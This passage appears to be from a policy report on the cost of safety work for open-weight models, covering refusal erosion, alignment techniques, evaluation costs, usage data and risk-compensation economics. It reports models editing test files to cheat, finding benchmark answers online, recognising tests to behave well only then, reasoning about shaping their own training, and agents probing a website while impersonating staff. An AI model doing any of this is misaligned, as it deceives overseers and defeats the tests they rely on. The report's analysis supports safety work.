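### Losing safety behaviour by accident

A company that adapts a downloaded model can accidentally damage its safety behaviour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Z.ai wrote the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI.

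This happens because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals, and ordinary training data does nothing to preserve that behavior. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 customer-service conversations. In nearly all of them, the right response is to do what the customer asks. Training improves the model's predictions of these helpful replies, and one easy way to do that is to make the model slightly more likely to comply with any request.

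A simple calculation shows why the company might not notice. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability σ(s), where s is higher for requests that look more dangerous, and fine-tuning lowers s by 2 for every request.

| Request | s before | Refused before | s after | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −6 | 0.2% | −8 | 0.03% |
| Harmful | 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |

In this hypothetical example, the model now complies with 27% of harmful requests instead of 5%. Customers with ordinary questions see no difference, except perhaps fewer unnecessary refusals, so the company's own product tests might show an improvement. Real models don't shift this uniformly.

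Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on other tasks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes experiments in which aligned models behaved badly in unrelated areas after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appears to involve "evil" personas that a model learns from its pretraining data. A company is unlikely to train on insecure code deliberately, but a large collection of old code could contain plenty of it.

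The company can take some cheap precautions. It can mix safety examples into its own data, and the Allen Institute's are free. Those free examples deal mostly with misuse, however, so they probably won't preserve a model's honesty on long tasks. The company can also use a drift penalty, though that slows the intended learning too. Most importantly, it can run the same refusal test before and after training. With GLM-5.3, a test of 1,000 harmful requests costs less than $15, including a second model to score the replies.

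Models built on an open model inherit its flaws as well as its strengths. If many companies build on the same few open models, their systems share the same weaknesses, and Tse and colleagues warn that many could fail at once as a result. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but each company must choose to adopt it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version will often have to repeat its training and tests to update, which gives it a reason to delay.

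### Failures that cheap techniques share

Developers often respond to the weaknesses of individual techniques by using several at once, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai examined how well this might protect against catastrophic harm from very capable systems. They took seven alignment techniques and judged whether each could fail under seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax
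- capability grows very quickly or to an extreme level
- models start pretending to be aligned early in development
- models collude with one another
- something triggers emergent misalignment
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge answers | 5 |
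| RLAIF | A model judges answers | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust a model's internal activity | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts for models, then train new models on the results | 2 |

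RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest alignment techniques to add to current training, and they fail under almost the same conditions. RLAIF also replaces human judges with a model, which could collude with the model being trained. By this analysis, switching from RLHF to RLAIF saves a developer money but adds the risk of collusion, and using RLAIF alongside RLHF gives little extra protection.

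Dung and Mai use arithmetic to explain why this matters. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability stays at 10%. Intermediate cases are also worrying. Suppose half of each technique's failures come from a single shared cause that arises 5% of the time. Two techniques then fail together about 5.3% of the time, and adding eight more lowers this only to 5.0%, because none of them helps when the shared cause is present.

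Cheap alignment techniques tend to share failures, but representation engineering is an exception. Dung and Mai describe it as cheap, though elsewhere they call its safety tax moderate, and it has only two of the weaknesses on their list. Chen and colleagues' $149 method of making preference pairs uses a related idea but feeds the results into ordinary preference training, so it probably has that training's weaknesses too. Combining representation engineering with debate would cover nearly every condition on the list, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

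These counts reflect Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Counting conditions also treats them all as equally likely. The entry for iterated amplification is doubtful too, because they mention deception and collusion as possible problems in the text but leave both out of the table. Still, the main point doesn't depend on the exact counts. Nearly all the cheap techniques train a finished base model on somebody's judgement of its answers, so they all fail when that judgement is wrong or when the model behaves differently outside training.

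### What evidence of alignment costs

The rarer the misbehaviour a developer wants to rule out, the more test runs it needs. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. A developer that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 runs with no misbehaviour.

The table below applies this rule to short requests and long tasks. A short request to GLM-5.3 costs about 1.3 cents, including having a model score the reply. For long tasks, the table assumes $2 per run, including an automated monitor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gave agents up to a million weighted tokens for some tasks. A million tokens from that model cost between 1.5 cents if it rereads stored text and $3.48 if it writes them all. The last column adds ten minutes of an expert's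 time per run at $128 an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Short requests | Long tasks, automated review | Long tasks, expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $4 | $600 | $7,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $39 | $6,000 | $70,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $390 | $60,000 | $700,000 |

Almost anyone can afford to test a model's refusals of simple requests. Ruling out rare misconduct in long tasks costs far more. Even at a misconduct rate of 0.01%, an agent that performs a million tasks a year would misbehave 100 times. The cost figures leave out writing the tests, which for a small project probably costs more than running them.

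Automated review accounts for most of the saving, and it works well in simple cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and checked the results against human review. A model acting as judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and hidden extra tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) needs no judge because it builds loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Detection is cheap and reliable for these planted loopholes, but an agent may also find loopholes that nobody planted.

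Automated monitors still need human work. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats its published rates as lower bounds. Test results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, found models so sensitive to simple prompt changes that it called such tests "noisy and easy to game". It recommends checking several wordings, which multiplies the number of runs.

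Expert attackers find problems that standard tests miss, but skill varies widely. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke at least one model. If each tester had the same 26% chance of success, a team of three would find nothing 40% of the time. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes for 19 competitions covering 147 models. That is about $6,800 per model or 12 cents per conversation, excluding the cost of staff, computing and recruiting thousands of participants.

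Testing agents safely adds another expense. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October 2026, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. A small team could cause a similar incident by testing an agent on an ordinary office computer with internet access.

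A developer can save money by choosing its own tests, but the results are likely to make its model look better than it is. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, included some unpublished ones, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. These tests measured capability, but a developer can choose alignment tests just as selectively.

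### The price of a delay

Tests are useful only if a developer is willing to act on a bad result, which can cost more than the testing. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The model deceived more and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

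GPT-6.2 Astra then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. The delay may have helped, but GPT-6.1 Astra has no comparable public results, so the size of any improvement is unknown. OpenAI could absorb the loss because it had other models to sell and another one nearly ready.

The same decision is harder for a developer with one product. In the low-cost budget given earlier, two people cost about $33,000 a month, so a one-month delay would cost more than twice the $13,000 set aside for testing, before lost sales. A month's delay would also put a near-frontier laboratory substantially further behind the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot released it, and another 30 days of safety work would have increased the gap to 94 days.

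### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is becoming less safe to assume. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, collects several examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In one, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark Anthropic was testing it on, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model that can do this could also recognise an alignment test and behave well while it lasts.

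Models can also take their own training into account. Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. GLM-5.3 is one of the models that small teams are most likely to adapt, and few of them would think to check for this reasoning.

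Some arithmetic shows how much information a test loses when models can recognise it. Suppose that, before testing, a developer puts the chance that its model is badly misaligned at 20%. A misaligned model fails the test 90% of the time, and an aligned one always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%.

Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It fails only 9% of the time, so after a pass the chance of misalignment is

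(0.2 × 0.91) / (0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 1) = 18.5%.

A developer learns almost nothing from a test that the model recognises as a test, even though it costs the same to run. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time for the same reason, such as an implausible company name or a file that no real office would have.

Cheap tests are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Small teams tend to use short artificial scenarios and public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. Realistic tests need convincing documents, working software and a long history of activity, much like the RL environments that cost laboratories up to $300,000 each. A company that hosts its own copy of a model can also watch how it behaves in real use, but the developer that released the weights cannot, because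 it has no access to other people's copies.

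## Who uses open-weight models and what safety work comes with them

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see most of the copies, so nobody knows exactly how many people use open-weight models. Researchers estimate use from downloads, adapted versions that people upload, text that passes through hosting services, and scientific papers. These measures differ on who the users are, but most show that use is growing quickly and that Chinese models have the largest share.

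### Downloads

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the platform's autumn report. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the most important language models there. By March 2026 people had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total of a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

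Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A program that fetches the same model every night for testing adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user. A company that serves a model to a million customers may have downloaded it only once. The counts also exclude downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope in China. Repeated downloads may distort the counts less than one would expect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, and its public dashboard, which relies on cruder public counts, gives only slightly different results.

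The choice of which models to count makes a bigger difference. Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads across the whole platform. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share at about 62% between March 2025 and March 2026, but they left out image generators and many small tools for sorting or searching text, which the platform's total includes.

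Download counts are also a poor measure of how much people use near-frontier models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters made up 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion made up 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which covers Hugging Face's summer report. Even among the language models in Lambert and Brand's data, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads. Few people own a machine that could run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most users reach such models through a host.

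Lambert and Brand partly adjust for model size by comparing each model's downloads with those of others in its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected of a large model, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected. American models of this size are more popular with people who download weights than the national totals suggest.

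Use is also concentrated. According to the summer report, 1.5% of the platform's models (about 44,000) account for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have fewer than 200 each. Safety work by a few large developers therefore reaches far more people than safety work by everyone else on the platform.

### Derivative models

A derivative is a version of a model that someone has trained further, compressed or converted to another format. By the end of July 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day, according to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The autumn report gives a figure above 170,000, which fits that rate. Luong (2026) had counted just over 100,000 in March, in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission.

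Many of these are repackaged copies of the same model. The account Unsloth, one of the largest sources of derivatives, publishes compressed copies and copies prepared for further training. Lambert and Brand tried to exclude such copies and ignored any derivative with five downloads or fewer. Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Llama. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the platform.

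The count also misses private work. Cursor spent perhaps $100 million adapting Kimi K2.5, but it sold the result as a product and did not publish the weights, so the project added nothing to a total that includes hobbyists' compressed copies of Qwen.

Derivative counts matter for alignment because each derivative starts with the behaviour of the model it adapts. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in that period, and often did little more than prepare a model for their own chips. An American company that downloads one of these adaptations still relies largely on the safety training done by Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

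### Hosted traffic

OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many hosts, publishes how much text, measured in tokens, each model processes. Open-weight models handled 71.7% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an automated digest of a Hugging Face post. Other figures make this plausible. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the open-weight share reached 56% in August at Vercel, which runs a similar service for software developers.

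The OpenRouter and Vercel figures cover customers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so these customers probably care more about price than most. The figures exclude ChatGPT use and companies' direct purchases from Anthropic, so we can't conclude from them that open-weight models account for most AI use worldwide.

The figures miss much open-weight use as well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. OpenRouter's November total for open and closed models together was about 30 trillion. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models but do not appear to publish separate figures for them. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

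Shares of tokens also overstate shares of spending. SnipVote's digest puts the average price of open-weight models at about a quarter of that of closed ones. If that ratio holds for the text customers actually buy, 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens would bring in

71.7 / (71.7 + 28.3 × 4) = 39% of the money.

Customers switch models quickly. Meta's models had 37.4% of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic in January 2025. A year later they had dropped out of the monthly top ten, while DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. An operator can often replace one model with another by changing a name in its software. The replacement may refuse different requests and behave differently in long tasks, so an operator that switches to save money should repeat its safety tests, although the software doesn't require it.

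### Businesses and researchers

American companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. The share was below 10% in early 2025. Companies that use OpenRouter are probably not representative of American business as a whole.

Much of this traffic comes from agents. The newest DeepSeek and GLM models handle about a fifth of agent-related requests on OpenRouter, according to Hugging Face's autumn report. Open-weight models did poorly in the tests of cheating and hijacking described earlier, and those weaknesses matter most in agent work.

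*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which model families researchers name in scientific papers, a measure of use that does not depend on a company's traffic. Among 2026 papers that used a single family, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the single-family papers and gpt-oss in 0.7%. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one and 62.1% included Qwen. These multi-family papers are weaker evidence of preference, because a researcher who compares ten models may rely on none of them.

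AI researchers are more likely to use open-weight models. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one. These researchers often need to retrain a model or look inside it, which the makers of closed models rarely allow.

### Hosted prices

Open-weight models are cheaper to use, but estimates of the difference range from less than twofold to more than tenfold.

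Hugging Face's autumn report gives list prices per million tokens written of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of designing simple web pages. The cost of finishing a job is a better guide than the price per token, since models differ in how much they write. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model used the same agent program, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

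The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, puts the median price of closed models at 5.6 times that of open ones, with an uncertainty range of 3.75 to 9.05. It found no clear change in the ratio since 2023. The analysis counts every model once, regardless of how many people use it. Mozilla compares only the top of the market, where the best open-weight model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one.

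| Comparison | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
|---|---|
| Best model of each kind, September 2026 | 1.7 |
| Average cost of a DeepSWE task, Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 | 3.4 |
| Average price on OpenRouter, November 2026 | about 4 |
| Median list price in OpenRouter's catalogue | 5.6 |
| Tokens written, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Cheap open-weight models may do poorly on harder work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the other open-weight models tested scored below 10%.

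The cost of safety filters explains little of the price difference between open-weight and closed models. OpenAI's open-weight classifier would add about 11% to the cost of a typical reply from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If a host passed that cost on to customers, an open-weight model that had been four times cheaper than a closed one would still be 3.6 times cheaper. The added cost matters more in competition between hosts, because two companies that serve the same weights sell nearly the same product, and a customer who shops by price may choose the one without the extra 11%.

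### What developers report about safety

Casper and colleagues examined what developers disclose about safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they selected the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year. They chose each organisation's most downloaded model or model family and read its technical report or model card, which describes a model and how its developer trained and tested it.

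| Safeguard | What it involves | Families that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded data curation | Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 |
| Tests of tampering | Checking how dangerous a model could become if someone altered it | 1 |
| Training to resist tampering | Making safeguards harder to undo | 0 |
| Staged release | Giving limited access before publishing the weights | 0 |
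| Provenance | Making copies and descendants of a model easier to trace | 0 |

IBM gave data curation a whole section in its documents for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each gave it roughly a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and the research model LLaDA did not mention any of the five safeguards. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on what gpt-oss could do if someone retrained it for harm. Casper and colleagues also read the documents for several image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. Only those for FLUX and Wan2.x mentioned safety-minded curation, in a few sentences each.

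Casper and colleagues caution that a developer marked "no mention" may have done the work without writing about it, or decided that the available methods were too immature to use. The survey also left out ordinary refusal training and external filters, so a model with five "no mention" entries may still refuse many harmful requests. Nor did it count separate safety classifiers, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all published. Some of the passages counted as curation describe later safety training, and Casper and colleagues did not judge whether any of the measures worked.

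Even with these cautions, the survey shows that a company could learn little about safety work from the documents before building on one of these models. Qwen, the most widely adapted family in the world, came with at most three sentences on keeping harmful material out of its training data.

Cost is a weak reason to skip curating training data. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The computing for Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, so 1% of that would be $27,500. But O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded many harmless documents, and a developer may not notice that a filter is badly designed until a long training run is over. Filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt on gpt-oss had no such effect. It seems to work better at removing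 whole fields of technical knowledge than at removing habits such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey for models released after October 2025, so it is hard to say whether reporting has improved. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI set a higher standard with Olmo 3 by publishing the safety examples themselves. Z.ai, which had five blanks, has since helped write a risk management framework, but the framework describes what developers should do, not what Z.ai did for a particular model. Mozilla checked 16 notable open-weight releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Without that account, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claim that it filtered its data.

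### What wider access has made possible

Some of the most careful work on open models comes from institutions with modest budgets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data along with its weights. In August 2026, it announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and lift the usual limits on download speed (Ai2, 2026). A university group can therefore copy the data, remove or add safety examples, and train a model to see what changes.

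A Swiss public consortium trained a national language model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Swiss officials and researchers can therefore inspect what went into the model. They can also keep using the same version indefinitely, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model.

Local control matters most where commercial developers see no market. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Agaram is a similar project for Tamil. Both projects gave a community a usable system that it had some say in, though neither provides evidence about refusals or honesty.

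A group with the weights can also write its own standard for the model's values and train the model on it. Ziems and colleagues point out that people may agree that a model should be safe or fair and still disagree about what that requires, and that most users have little influence over the developers who decide. Since a judging model's assumptions would affect its judgments on disputed questions, local people would have to make at least some of the comparisons. At the earlier estimate of $3 to $6 per comparison for skilled generalists, 5,000 comparisons would cost $15,000 to $30,000, which a university or a ministry could afford.

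Safety researchers also use open-weight models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) credits open models with letting researchers audit training datasets, develop training methods that make models safer and discover how brittle existing safeguards are. When DeepSeek released R1's weights in 2025, outside researchers could study the internal workings of a near-frontier reasoning model, which they could not do with its closed rivals.

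Several methods described earlier also depended on open models or recipes, including Chen and colleagues' way of making preference data and Tice and colleagues' alignment pretraining. Companies can also apply such findings to closed models, so the benefit is not limited to people who download weights.

Small developers can also use ready-made safety tools. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard are free classifiers. With these and the Allen Institute's safety data, a team of two could assemble a reasonable set of protections in a few weeks, which most small companies could not have done in 2022.

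According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise that researchers who test safety in good faith will face no penalties, and some discourage testing through licence terms or technical barriers. Developers could remove these obstacles with little effort or expense.

### Where the safety work does not reach

Far fewer people use models from careful developers than from the leading companies. On 4 September 2026, both Z.ai and the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released large open-weight models. In an early count on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 410,100 downloads and the institute's K2-Horizon had 1,200. GLM-5.3 also scored higher on a general capability index, 48.6 to 37.8, and most people choose the stronger model. A public institute can publish excellent safety data, but most users will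 benefit only if companies like Alibaba and Z.ai adopt it.

The many little-used derivatives of open-weight models are probably the least documented. Someone who uploads a retrained version of Qwen has no obligation to test it or explain what changed. Hugging Face has content rules, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms of its size struggle to find models that break them. They also report that people have modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that enough modification can undo any model's safeguards.

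Tracing these versions is difficult. Hugging Face relies on labels that name the parent model, which uploaders can omit. Researchers can infer some family relationships from the weights alone, but doing this for the whole platform would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on models that combine several parents. Watermarks in a model's weights or output often disappear after ordinary changes such as compression. If Alibaba found a serious flaw in Qwen, it could not contact everyone who had built on the model.

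Each company that hosts an open-weight model decides for itself whether to check who its customers are, watch for misuse or filter requests and replies. There is no public count of how many hosts use filters, although their choices affect most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Until hosts publish this information, a business that rents an open-weight model should assume that requests and replies are not filtered unless its contract promises otherwise.

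People who run models on their own machines have no host, so they have only the safeguards in the weights. For most of the popular models of 2025, the documents give little idea of how well those safeguards would last. *Open AI in the Wild* studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for such users, and found them working around limited hardware to keep control of their models and make them reliable. Most of these reasons are harmless, and the models that fit on a home computer are generally far less capable than GLM-5.3.

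## Whether cheaper safety lowers risk: the economic models

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, which is the classic example of risk compensation. Several economists have since modelled when the same effect could cancel the benefit of making AI safer. Their models treat safety as something developers produce at a higher or lower cost and don't represent particular techniques, so they can show which conditions matter but not how large the effect is.

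### One developer choosing how much risk to take

The simplest model comes from Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has a single developer, who decides how capable a system to release after other people have done an amount S of safety work. Capability, C, covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, and the unit is the benefit to the developer. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−C/S). A disaster gives the developer a payoff of 0. Otherwise it gets C + k, where k measures how much better it considers a world without the system than a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore

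e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The developer keeps adding capability until the next small increase would lower the chance of survival by the same percentage as it raises the payoff. The percentage gain per unit of capability is 1/(C + k) and the percentage loss is 1/S. Setting them equal gives

C = S − k,

as long as S is greater than k. If it isn't, the developer releases nothing and survival is certain.

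Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The developer chooses a capability C of 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. If S doubled to 4 and capability stayed at 1, survival would rise to 0.78. But the developer's best choice is now a capability of 3, so survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 0.47. Doubling S halves the proportional drop in survival from a small increase in capability, so the developer doubles C + k from 2 to 4. Since k is fixed at 1, C triples.

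This raises the developer's expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, so the extra risk is worth taking by the developer's own standards. People who would suffer in a disaster but get little of the benefit may disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to reduce them.

The effect of safety work also depends on k. If the developer thinks a world without the system is as bad as a disaster, k is 0 and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work others do. If it thinks such a world is even worse, k is negative and safety work raises survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, and in that case safety work lowers survival.

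This result assumes that the developer can always gain from more capability. In practice there is a limit, because a more capable system costs more to build and customers will pay only so much for it. The table compares the developer's choices with no limit and with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
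| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it cannot use further safety work to justify more capability, so the gains only raise survival. But S has to triple, from 2 to 6, before survival returns to its starting level.

Trammell finds the same pattern in aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Making aircraft safe enough for general use increased the number of deaths. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. In NASCAR racing, by contrast, going slightly faster can win the race, and the evidence that drivers offset safety improvements is especially strong.

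Many studies in other fields have found little or no risk compensation. Trammell replies that it can take years to appear, since drivers have to notice that their cars are safer and then change their habits. The same could be true of AI. Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, but gives no evidence that this happened with any particular release.

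### Whether developers are holding back

How far this applies to AI depends on how much developers hold back for the sake of safety. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that they were not holding back much, so there was little restraint for safety work to reduce. Trammell agreed that this was probably true in 2024 but expected it to change as systems became more dangerous.

Safety concerns have limited some releases at the frontier. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, and Anthropic gives only selected partners access to the less restricted version of its strongest model. Better alignment techniques could lead such companies to hold back less. Near-frontier developers seem to be limited mainly by computing power and by how quickly they can learn from the leaders, so cheaper alignment is more likely to make their models safer without also leading them to take more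 risks.

However, the ceiling can rise too, because preference training makes a model more pleasant to use as well as safer, which makes a wide release more profitable. In the example above, raising S from 4 to 10 does not improve survival if the same techniques raise the ceiling from 3 to 7.5.

A developer can also be wrong about how safe its system is. Suppose S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, because a cheap technique has made the model look better behaved without making it any safer. The developer chooses a capability of 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to e^(−3/2), or 0.22. If S had really risen to 4, survival would be 0.47. A developer that makes the opposite mistake, believing S is 2 when it is 4, chooses a capability of 1, and survival is 0.78 rather than 0.47. Evidence about how well a technique works can therefore matter as much as the technique itself.

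### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety advances to make their models more capable. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) explores this with an interactive model. Each company has a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable product if nothing goes wrong. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company could make its product safer without losing performance. But if its rivals use the breakthrough to build something more capable, a company that doesn't do the same will probably lose to them.

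Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, describes a case in which everyone knows how to make AI safer, but competition offsets the entire benefit, so the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

This model also has a performance boundary, beyond which better performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety already operate at this boundary, so a safety improvement always reduces the risk from their products. Companies that care somewhat about safety operate below it and can respond to an improvement by taking more risk, so only a large improvement is sure to reduce the risk from their products.

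Safety techniques therefore do the most good in the hands of the least careful companies. But the economic model assumes that every company has the technique and can apply it at low cost. A careless company is unlikely to pay much for safety, so it may adopt the technique only if the price is low. This is a good argument that cheaper alignment spreads safety, but it applies only to techniques that make an AI model safer, not merely more agreeable.

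Total risk can also rise in the model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states. It finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. It also finds that a state slightly behind a highly hostile rival will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state does not use the risky technology until it catches up. Cheap techniques that help followers could therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how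 hostile the competitors are and how close the race already is.

### Cheaper computing and cheaper safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a related question about the price of computing. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If X_p is the amount spent on performance and X_s the amount spent on safety, then

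performance: p = B · X_p^β

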